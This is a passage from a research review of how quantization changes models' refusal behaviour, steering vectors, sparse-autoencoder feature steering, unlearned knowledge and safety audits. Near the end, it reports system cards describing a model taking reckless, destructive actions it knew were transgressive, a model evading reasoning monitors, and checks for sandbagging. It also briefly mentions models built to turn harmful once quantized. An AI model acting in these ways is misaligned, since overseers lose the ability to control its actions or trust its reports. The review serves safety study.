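| | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the 16-bit direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Average cosine between halves of the prompts, same model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Verdict | No movement detected | Rotation |

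Across 200 random splits of the prompts, the cosine between the INT4 model's directions computed from the two halves had a standard deviation of 0.0052. The cosine of 0.9647 is three standard deviations below the average, and Varshney's rule required two, so the direction probably turned, by about 15 degrees. The rule can't detect a drop in cosine smaller than about 0.01, so the INT8 result doesn't rule out a small turn.

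A fifteen-degree turn is not large for a refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how stable these directions are under resampling, without any compression, in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The cosines were mostly above 0.9, but in some layers of Qwen3-8B they were only 0.7 to 0.8, or 37 to 46 degrees. It is more useful to ask whether a fifteen-degree turn changes the effect of steering.

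### Steering at equal effect

Bhandari and Wade provide the most thorough comparison of steering across precisions. They tested the chat models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B at 16 bits, in INT8 and in NF4. One vector made answers more positive or negative, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and another made the model's reasoning longer or shorter. They used Gemma only in the length experiment.

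They ran every combination five times with fresh prompts, for 105 runs in all. Within each run, they used the same contrasting texts at all three precisions but computed a separate vector from each model's own activations, so all their results are for refitted vectors. They explicitly leave reusing the 16-bit vector at the other two precisions for later work, and they dropped refusal from the study before collecting the results reported here.

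Steering usually makes a model worse at other things, and they wanted to know whether quantization increases this cost. They compared the models at equal effect, using for each one the strength $\alpha^*$ at which the change in behaviour reached a fixed level, usually half of the largest change seen at 16 bits. The cost is the accuracy lost on GSM8K between no steering and $\alpha^*$:

$$\text{cost} = a(0) - a(\alpha^*).$$

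Suppose steering takes a 16-bit model from 91% to 86% and its NF4 copy from 87% to 84%. The costs are 5 and 3 points, so the contrast between them is -2, and steering was cheaper on the NF4 copy. These are the real contrasts for sentiment, in percentage points with 90% intervals:

| | INT8 minus 16-bit | NF4 minus 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | -1.1 (-3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (-1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (-3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (-5.5 to 7.9) |
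| Mistral-7B | -2.4 (-7.0 to 2.2) | -8.0 (-13.5 to -2.4) |
| All three | -1.0 (-2.6 to 0.7) | -1.7 (-6.7 to 3.3) |

Before collecting data, they decided to call two losses equivalent if the whole interval for the difference between them lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled INT8 result meets this standard, and the NF4 result is inconclusive. They treat both results as descriptive because they have data for only three of the 12 planned combinations of model and behaviour so far.

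A margin of 3 points is wide, given that steering caused a loss of only 2 to 5 points at 16 bits. This hardly matters for INT8, where the upper limit is 0.7 points. For NF4 the upper limit is 3.3, so the data don't rule out that quantization doubles this loss in some models.

The pooled NF4 figure also combines results that vary between models by more than the limit Bhandari and Wade had set for pooling. The contrasts are slightly positive for Qwen and Llama but strongly negative for Mistral.

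Steering appeared to reduce Mistral's GSM8K accuracy less under NF4 because quantization alone had already lowered it by 18 points, from 54.5% to 36.5%, leaving less for steering to remove. The smaller drop is therefore no practical benefit to an operator. (Unsteered accuracy in INT8 was 48.0%, and the separate sentiment runs gave nearly the same figures.) Bhandari and Wade write that the other three models' unsteered accuracy varied by under four points, but Gemma's dropped by five, from 81.7% to 76.7%.

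They also found that the choice of benchmark can completely hide the accuracy lost to steering. They first tried MMLU, where the model picks an answer in a single pass, and accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. They were steering only the last token, so the vector was applied just once per question. When they steered every token as a check, MMLU accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. On GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning, so every generated token is steered.

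The refitted vectors were close to their 16-bit counterparts, with cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Under NF4, Llama's vectors changed direction the most (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma's the least (0.988 to 0.990). Bhandari and Wade attribute the unchanged costs to this similarity. But they steered each model with its own vector, so steering could have worked just as well even if the vectors had been completely different. The cosines are more relevant to steering the quantized model with the 16-bit vector, which they didn't test.

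### The failure at high strength

The main danger in steering reasoning length was using too much strength. Lengthening worked gradually at first, and Qwen's median answer at 16 bits grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose to 40. Beyond a certain strength, answers ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and at still higher strengths every generation failed. Shortening hardly worked. Answers became 12% to 30% shorter, depending on the model, and when the strength was raised one or two steps further, the model returned nothing.

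For each model, the table gives the range of strengths with few or no failures and the average length of the activation vector at the steered layer.

| | Clean range of strengths | Average activation length | Range as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | -40 to 40 | 267 | -0.15 to 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -6 to 8 | 9.4 | -0.64 to 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | -4 to 4 | 10.4 | -0.38 to 0.38 |
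| Gemma-2-9B | -200 to 200 | 403 | -0.50 to 0.50 |

Bhandari and Wade stress how widely the ranges differ. Gemma's is fifty times as wide as Mistral's. But the effect of a steering strength depends on the scale of the activations it is added to, and the last column shows that much of the difference comes from that scale.

Quantization left the pattern broadly unchanged, with similar curves and failures at similar strengths for all three precisions. The measurements are too coarse to support much more than that, because each run used about ten prompts per strength and the clean ranges of Llama and Mistral leave only about one step of margin.

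A small shift in the required strength could still matter. In the sentiment experiment, the strength needed after quantization ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit strength. If a quantized Mistral needed only 0.74 times as much for length, an operator who kept the old setting of 4 would get the effect that 5.4 has on the 16-bit model, which is outside the clean range. Some of the spread in these ratios is probably sampling noise, so the old setting may still work, but the ratios are a reason to recheck it.

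The cliff also made the cost comparison for length unreliable. The search for $\alpha^*$ counted empty answers as having length zero, so for three of the four models, complete collapse registered as the largest effect and determined the search's target. Bhandari and Wade found the error and excluded steering strengths with failure rates above 10%, but they don't claim a reliable cost for length at any precision.

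Varshney saw a similar sharp drop when steering refusal. A vector scaled to the activation's length made Qwen refuse nearly all harmless requests, but at four times that length the refusal rate was zero at every precision. The model may have been producing gibberish, but Varshney didn't measure output quality.

### Carrying a full-precision vector over

Makarov (2026) ran the missing experiment a month later in *One Vector or Many?*. Makarov fitted steering vectors at 16 bits to make the text of two base models, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, less toxic, then applied them unchanged to the NF4 versions and compared them with vectors refitted on those versions.

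The plain vector $\Delta$ is the average middle-layer activation on 2,000 non-toxic comments minus the average on 2,000 toxic ones. Makarov added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the activation at every token while the models continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts for up to 50 tokens each. A classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

Makarov also tested a more elaborate method that pushes different tokens in different directions. It groups the toxic activations into $k$ clusters and gives each cluster its own displacement $D_i$ towards non-toxic text. A token with activation $x$ receives a weighted mixture,

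$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\,D_i,$$

with more weight on the clusters nearest to it. With one cluster, this is just the plain vector. With several, the displacements still average out to it if each cluster counts in proportion to its share $p_i$ of the toxic activations:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i D_i = \Delta.$$

This holds because the clusters together must move the toxic average to the non-toxic average, however the method pairs them. So if a token's weights are close to the cluster shares, its push is close to $\Delta$, and any change in $\Delta$ also changes the push. The version that Makarov calls selective has 32 clusters and concentrates the weight much more on the nearest ones, so its push can differ from the plain vector.

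#### How far NF4 moves the push

For the plain vector and for clustered versions whose weights stay near the cluster shares, refitting on the NF4 model changed the average push by 11% to 13% of its length. Refitting on the INT8 model changed it by only 2% to 3%. For the selective version, refitting on the NF4 model changed it by 11% to 16%.

Most of this difference is a change in direction. The cosine between the full-precision and NF4 versions of the plain vector, computed from one average per comment, was 0.993 to 0.996. Two vectors of equal length with those cosines differ by 9% to 12% of their length, so a change in length accounts for little of the difference.

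To judge whether 11% to 13% is a lot, Makarov refitted the method at full precision on random 80% subsets of the data. NF4 moved the push two to four times as far as that. But a subset shares all of its data with the full set, so it gives too small a baseline. If $v$ is the variance of a single data point and $N$ the number of points, the average of an 80% subset differs from the full average with variance

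$$\left(\frac{1}{0.8}-1\right)\frac{v}{N} = 0.25\,\frac{v}{N},$$

while the averages of two separate samples of size $N$ differ with variance $2v/N$. That is eight times as large, so the typical distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as large. Measured against this, NF4 moved the push 0.7 to 1.5 times as far as fitting it on a completely new set of comments would. An operator who wouldn't worry about the choice of training comments has little reason to worry about a shift of this size.

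#### What the 14% bound means

At strength 3, the selective version removed 88% to 92% of the NF4 models' toxicity, whether Makarov carried it over or refitted it. For the plain vector and the two clustered versions that use cluster shares, carrying over was never significantly worse than refitting. Makarov concludes from the 95% intervals that carrying over adds at most 14% of the toxicity that plain steering leaves.

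This is 14% of a small number. The table works it out at strength 3, using the full-precision models' average scores.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity without steering | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| With the plain vector | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Most that carrying over could add | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| The same, as a share of the reduction | 2% | 4% |
| With the selective version | 0.015 | 0.020 |

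The bound therefore rules out any serious loss of effect, since the experiment should have detected it if the old vector had lost even a tenth of its effect on the NF4 model. Before any steering, NF4 quantization itself raised Granite's toxicity by 12%, or about 0.026, which is nearly four times the most that reusing the old vector could add at strength 3.

The bound is proportionally looser for the selective version, because that version leaves less toxicity. An extra 0.007 on Granite would be about a third of the 0.020 that remains. On these data, a carried-over map could therefore leave noticeably more toxic text than a refitted one, even though both remove most of it.

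Makarov didn't set an acceptable difference in advance, and so calls the result an absence of evidence, not a test of equivalence. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Makarov refitted each version once on each NF4 model, so an unusually good or bad refit could have shifted the comparison. An average score reveals little about rare but severe outputs. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments used to derive the vectors.

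Refitting isn't always safer either. One clustered version ignores the cluster shares, so its average push need not match $\Delta$. In four of six comparisons, the refitted map for this version left significantly more toxicity than the carried-over one. At full precision, changing only the random seed of the clustering had changed this version's push by 12% to 29%, so a refit on any model gives a rather different map.

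#### Vectors that turn further

The largest gap in the evidence is that Makarov tested vectors whose direction barely changed under compression. At a cosine of 0.945, the lowest that Bhandari and Wade measured for Llama-3.1-8B under NF4, the old and new vectors differ by about 33% of their length. The refusal direction in Varshney's INT4 model differs by about 27%. Both differences are more than twice the shift that Makarov tested. Most of the old vector would still lie along the new one, which is encouraging, but the effect of the remaining part is unknown.

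Varshney ran the corresponding test for refusal, applying the 16-bit direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B at three precisions, with four kinds of intervention and three strengths. The test produced 45,000 answers, but Varshney withholds the rates because nobody has checked the phrase-matching classifier against human labels and some of the effects are only a few points. The only relevant observation so far is that removing the 16-bit direction suppressed a large share of refusals at every precision, including INT4. This makes a complete failure to transfer unlikely, at least for that model, but it doesn't show how much weaker the intervention became.

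### Steering with individual SAE features

No published experiment appears to steer a quantized model with an individual SAE feature and compare the result with full precision. The related experiments that state a precision run at 16 bits. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steers Gemma-3-12B in BF16 with three features. Bhandari and Wade mention a study by Chang and Yasin that steers an 8-bit Gemma-2-2B on factual questions, but that study uses activation steering and has no matched full-precision run.

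The results for steering vectors may carry over when a team simply adds the feature's decoder direction, which doesn't involve the encoder. They are a poorer guide to clamping, which O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. Clamping reads the feature's current activation $h_j$ and replaces it with a chosen value $c$. Since they also add back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, this amounts to

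$$x' = x + (c - h_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction.

The size of the change now depends on the encoder's output, which rounding can distort. Suppose $h_j$ should be 3 on some token, but rounding pushes the feature below its threshold and the encoder returns 0. Clamping to 12 then adds 12 units instead of 9, which is a third too much. Clamping to 0, which is how one would suppress the feature, removes nothing when it should remove 3 units. Suppression is therefore likely to be more fragile than boosting. Boosting should be affected less when the feature is usually inactive, because $h_j$ is then close to zero with or without rounding.

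Even boosting leaves little room for error, though, as the full-precision results for Phi-3 Mini show:

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests (WildGuard) | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Refusals of safe requests (WildGuard) | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 70% | 36% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusal of harmful requests by five points and lowered the MMLU score by 23 points. If quantization made the later layers respond to a clamp of 10 as they now respond to 12, the model would do slightly better on a safety test because it would refuse slightly more harmful requests, and the damage would appear only in the other three rows of the table.

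*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for the Qwen3 chat models and a case study of steering refusal through selected features. Repeating that case study on NF4 copies of these models, with the same features and strengths, would show whether feature steering transfers. Comparing clamping with plain addition would also show how much of any loss in steering effect comes from the encoder.

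## Whether similar behaviour shows similar internals

A team that has just compressed a model rarely has time to repeat every study of its internals, but it usually has benchmark scores to compare with the original's. If a model can lose its safety behaviour while keeping its general quality, or if two models can behave alike for different internal reasons, the team cannot infer from matching scores that the safety findings still hold.

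### Cases where quality held and refusal fell

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for models that kept their quality but not their refusals. The study covers six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 45 quantized versions of them. These versions were either GGUF files, from 8 bits down to Q2_K (fewer than 3 bits per weight), or 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints.

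Kadadekar measured quality on 735 ordinary prompts per version, largely by how closely the answers matched reference answers. One of the quality measures, BERTScore, compares embeddings instead of exact words. The safety tests used harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar counted a version as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met both conditions, and a tenth just missed.

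| Model | Version | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | -13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |
| | Q2_K (just missed) | -2.1 | -11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | -12.3 |

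An AI judge, gemma3:12b, also labelled the answers, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them. The two agreed on 89.9%, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. But the refusal rates in the table, which are not based on the judge's labels, appear to come from matching phrases in the answers. The two methods can give very different results, with a 65-point gap for the Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S version changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S case in the table would not meet the 10-point cutoff.

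The type of quantizer seemed to matter more than the number of bits. AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M all use 4 to 5 bits per weight. By the judge's labels, refusal changed by up to 57 points under AWQ and up to 51 under GPTQ, but by less than 3 in every Q4_K_M version.

Some of this contrast may come from the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama, which applies each model's chat template automatically, and ran the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints in other libraries. By the study's own counts, the originals used as baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series. If so, each AWQ or GPTQ result reflects a change of software as well as weights. Leaving out the chat template, for example, could make a model refuse much less. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore also rose by more than 8 points, which suggests that something besides rounding changed, because rounding to 4 bits should not improve answers that much. Running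 the 16-bit models in the same libraries, with the same prompts, would show how much of the contrast comes from the software.

The three GGUF cases don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that refusal can fall while quality holds. But refusal falls by only 11 to 14 points in these cases, and two of them use Q2_K, a format that operators already treat with caution.

Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the versions of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, positive and negative correlations would be equally likely in each model, and all six models would share a sign only about 3% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship differs between models.

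### Rounding compared with random changes

When refusal changes after quantization, the particular pattern of rounding errors may be the cause, or any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the quantized versions ran in the same program as the originals, and the llama.cpp versions had their own 16-bit baselines. This setup avoids the software problem described above.

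Kaya used two tests. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and has to continue an answer whose first eight tokens already comply. In the free start, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and answers from the beginning. An AI judge then decides whether the answer does what the user asked.

The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers more often after a forced start (24.2%, up from 18.0%). The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance wasn't simply due to better recognition of harm.

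The size of the Qwen result is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand without knowing which model had written which. Those labels give an estimated rise of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the disagreement between Kaya's labels and the AI judge's involves answers in which the model had just started to comply when it reached the 128-token limit.

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya calculated the error $E$ that 4-bit rounding adds to each weight matrix $W$, then built modified versions of $W$. The mirrored version uses $W - E$. The shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian versions replace them with random noise of the same size. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points.

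| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Mirrored error | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random changes have an average effect close to zero in both models (+0.4 and -1.1), while the mirrored error shifts behaviour in the opposite direction from the real error. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error rather than on its size.

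That is a fair reading, but it doesn't make rounding special. If a small change to the weights affects the compliance rate in proportion to its size, then

$$\Delta(W+aE) \approx a\,(g\cdot E),$$

where $g$ describes how sensitive the rate is to each weight. Reversing $E$ reverses the effect and doubling it doubles the effect, whatever $E$ is. A particular sample of Gaussian noise should therefore show the same pattern when mirrored and scaled, which Kaya didn't test.

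A better test is whether real rounding has a larger effect than a typical random change. For Llama, the six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real result lies 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen, it lies 2.8 standard deviations away. With only six samples, this is weak evidence for Llama and suggestive evidence for Qwen. Kaya's intervals for the difference between real and random changes suggest much more certainty, but they account only for the choice of prompts, not the choice of random changes. A few dozen more random versions would give a clearer answer.

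Nothing here shows that 4-bit rounding harms safety in a way that other disturbances of the same size don't. The change in refusal rate for each quantized version is more like a random draw from a distribution centred near zero, and it can be several points in either direction. This would also explain why studies of different versions disagree about whether quantization makes models safer or less safe.

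Results from other quantizers are consistent with this. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama one (+1.0), and Q4_K_M produced neither, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format. But the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B under GPTQ. Kadadekar found that the model refused about 21 points less often, while Kaya found that it complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. This disagreement is another reason to check the software in Kadadekar's study, though it isn't a failed replication, because the prompts and GPTQ implementations differed.

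A likelihood check can miss a change in behaviour. The half-size error raised Llama's loss by only 0.005 per token on the original model's own harmless answers, but compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

A compressed model can refuse at the same rate as the original and still give different answers. The 8-bit versions showed no significant shift in the forced-start test, but only 7% to 35% of their answers matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, with changes in each direction cancelling out. An audit that explains why the original model refused a particular request can therefore be wrong about the served model even when their refusal rates match.

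### Changed refusals with intact directions

Internal measurements can also look reassuring when behaviour has changed. Kadadekar ran four internal probes on 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ models to see whether they could identify the dangerous cases:

- The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not separate dangerous versions from neutral ones.
- The refusal direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the original in every quantized version, dangerous or not.
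- Changes in the model's confidence were no more informative.
- The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true of safe versions too.

The refusal-direction result resembles the result from the disconnected toy model, where the monitor kept working after the model stopped refusing. The cosine similarity doesn't show whether harmful prompts still produce as much activation along the direction, or whether later layers still respond to it.

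But the test was too small to rule out a useful probe. Only 11 of the 17 models were quantized, and seven of those were hidden dangers, which left at most four for comparison. Two of the four were versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had lost both refusal and quality. A probe that perfectly detected lost refusal would have flagged those two as well, so it would have done badly at picking out the seven. Another, simpler explanation for the intact directions is that changes in software or prompt format caused much of the lost refusal. The directions would then show little change, because the probes compared 16-bit and quantized models within the same software.

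Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals. Dangerous versions tended to replace their stock opening phrases with more varied ones. A score that combined four such features flagged all ten cases and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. However, Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using these same versions. The screen also needs the model's answers to harmful requests, and an operator who has those can check directly whether they are refusals.

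Kaya measured something closer to the mechanism, the activation's component along the original model's refusal direction just before the model generates a token. In the forced-start test, 4-bit rounding reduced this component in Qwen by 0.80, as expected for a model that refuses less. But one of the Gaussian changes reduced it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. In the free-start test, 4-bit rounding reduced it by 1.42 without significantly changing compliance.

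Llama fits somewhat better. Across 14 versions, a larger component along the refusal direction was associated with less compliance (a rank correlation of -0.54). The version with twice the rounding error is a clear exception, because it had the largest fall in compliance but its component also fell. The component can therefore change when behaviour does not, or change opposite to the expected way when behaviour does. Kaya measured only correlations, so intervening on the direction in these versions could still show that it affects refusal.

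### Recognising danger before the answer begins

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model detects a dangerous request before it starts its answer. They used J-space, a set of directions in the activations that correspond to words the model could produce later.

The method starts by estimating how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final activation at the same token or a later one. Averaging these effects over 100 ordinary texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, known as the Jacobian lens. Applying it to the activation $h_\ell$ at the last token of a prompt gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

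$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and norm is its final normalization step. The researchers take the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and count how many belong to a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot". The total over all layers is the prompt's danger score.

They calculated this score for 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, then used AUC to measure how well it separated the two groups. They repeated the test at 16 bits, INT8 and NF4. A separate grader marked the models' answers to the forbidden requests as harmful or not. INT8 changed the AUC by at most 0.011 in any model. The 4-bit results varied more:

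| | AUC, 16-bit | AUC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

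Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest using the score as a check that could reveal damage before harmful answers become more common. Their data can't show whether this works, because the share of harmful answers didn't rise in any of the six models at 4 bits. Recognition fell most in Qwen3-1.7B, which gave slightly fewer harmful answers after quantization. The check might still detect a weakness that only stronger attacks would expose, but the researchers tested only plain requests.

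The researchers also propose a second warning sign, based on words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". Quantization shifted these words towards dangerous prompts in three of the Qwen3 models, which they call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Harmful answers didn't increase in those models either. The researchers acknowledge that the same words also occur in polite refusals, so the shift may reflect only a change in wording.

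AUC rose at 4 bits for the model with refusal removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues think rounding may have erased part of the edit that removed refusal. They write that quantization also restored some refusals, but the measured refusal rate was zero before and after quantization. The fall in harmful answers from 90.4% to 87.5% is about nine requests out of 313, which could easily be noise.

The researchers estimated a new lens for every model at every precision, so the stable AUCs apply to lenses fitted to the model being tested. A lens fitted to the 16-bit model might work less well on the 4-bit one.

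Even without quantization, models that recognise dangerous requests equally well can behave differently. The Qwen3-4B version with extra safety training separates dangerous from harmless requests as well as the ordinary version does, but the grader marked seven times as many of its answers as harmful. Its training had penalised plain refusals, so it tends to explain that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative. The grader may have marked some safe answers as harmful, in which case the actual difference in behaviour is smaller.

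### Words that a model can use but not define

A test can also miss damage because it is too easy. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (October 2026), Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak tested 27 models in GGUF formats on 429 rare English words. One task was to write three sentences that included a given word, and the other was to define it. The first task requires only the word itself, which is in the prompt, but defining the word requires knowing what it means.

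The 16-bit version of Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The Q2_K version wrote that "dirge" wasn't a recognised English word, but still produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The table gives the results for four models before and after quantization to Q2_K.

| | Words used | Words defined | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% to 89% | 84% to 48% | 48% |
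| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% to 93% | 72% to 37% | 138% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% to 58% | 82% to 32% | 158% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 91% | 90% to 87% | 45% |

Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions even at Q2_K, and Q4_K_M did little damage to models with at least 1 billion parameters. Three models stopped producing usable text at Q2_K, a failure that any test would reveal.

Perplexity rose by nearly the same percentage in Granite and Qwen2.5-7B, but Granite lost 44% of its definitions and Qwen lost 4%. The rise in perplexity therefore couldn't show how many definitions a particular model had lost. Across nine sets of files, though, larger rises in perplexity almost always went with larger losses of definitions (a rank correlation of 0.96).

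Defining a word is harder than repeating it, so any damage might affect definitions more. To check this, Singh and colleagues tested 100 common words on some of the models. Granite lost only 12% of its common-word definitions at Q2_K, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Six of the eight models below 2 billion parameters lost significantly more definitions of rare words than of common ones.

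Singh and colleagues hypothesise that this is connected to Duan's finding that most SAE features blur before they are badly damaged. A blurred feature may still work by itself, but a definition combines several features, and the combination may fail. For example, if a definition needs five features and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only 59% of the time. If a common word has a backup for each feature, at least one feature in each pair works 99% of the time, and the whole definition works 95% of the time.

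Pooling may protect probes, but it wouldn't help here if a definition needs every one of its features to be right. The numbers are invented, however, and Singh and colleagues measured no features. They give two other possible reasons for the gap. GGUF's K-quant formats keep the input and output word matrices at higher precision, which helps with copying a word. Quantization also tends to change the answers a model was least sure of, which probably include definitions of rare words.

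The result matters for feature labels whichever explanation is right. A feature that is active whenever the word "dirge" appears could pass Duan's survival test in the Q2_K model because the word is still in the text. An auditor could not tell from this whether the model had retained the word's meaning.

### Knowledge that returns after quantization

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as the text of copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that some of this knowledge comes back when the model is quantized. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

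The likely reason is that unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities change the weights very little, and rounding can erase changes that small. The full-precision model behaves as if the knowledge were gone, although its weights are still close to those of a model that has it.

The 2024 paper also proposed a remedy: making larger changes to the weights most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. Later work has tried using LoRA to concentrate the unlearning in a low-rank update large enough to survive rounding. With both approaches, making the unlearning more durable risks damaging other things the model has learned.

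In those experiments the knowledge returned by accident. Earlier studies cited by Kaya show that an attacker can also deliberately produce a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

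## Auditing the served model: what carries over and what must be redone

An audit of a 16-bit checkpoint can miss a behaviour that appears only after quantization. Anyone who relies on an audit therefore needs to know which copy of the model the auditors examined. For commercial models, one place to look is the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.

### What system cards disclose

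Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* describes an alignment assessment that looks for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. The assessment used three kinds of internal analysis: SAE features, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence each other and the output) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

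Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". Here "new" means relative to Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Whether the finding applies to the Opus 5 that users reach therefore depends on which versions of both models Anthropic examined.

OpenAI also reads activations while its models are in use. According to its *Path to Astra*, the safeguards for GPT-5.6 include activation classifiers that detect cyber abuse. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, may increase the need for such tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and can sometimes evade monitors of that reasoning when told to. OpenAI concludes that auditing techniques must go beyond reading what the model writes. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"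 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that activation monitoring is one of the ideas OpenAI may integrate.

Not every result in a model card describes the released version. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) by reviewing 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the transcripts came from a mix of sources, including two partially trained snapshots and the final one.

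A clean result proves less when fewer of the audited transcripts come from the released snapshot. If an auditor finds no cases in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 transcripts from the released snapshot, that upper limit would be about 0.3%. If only 300 of the 1,000 came from that snapshot, the limit would be about 1%, because the other 700 would come from models that users never reach.

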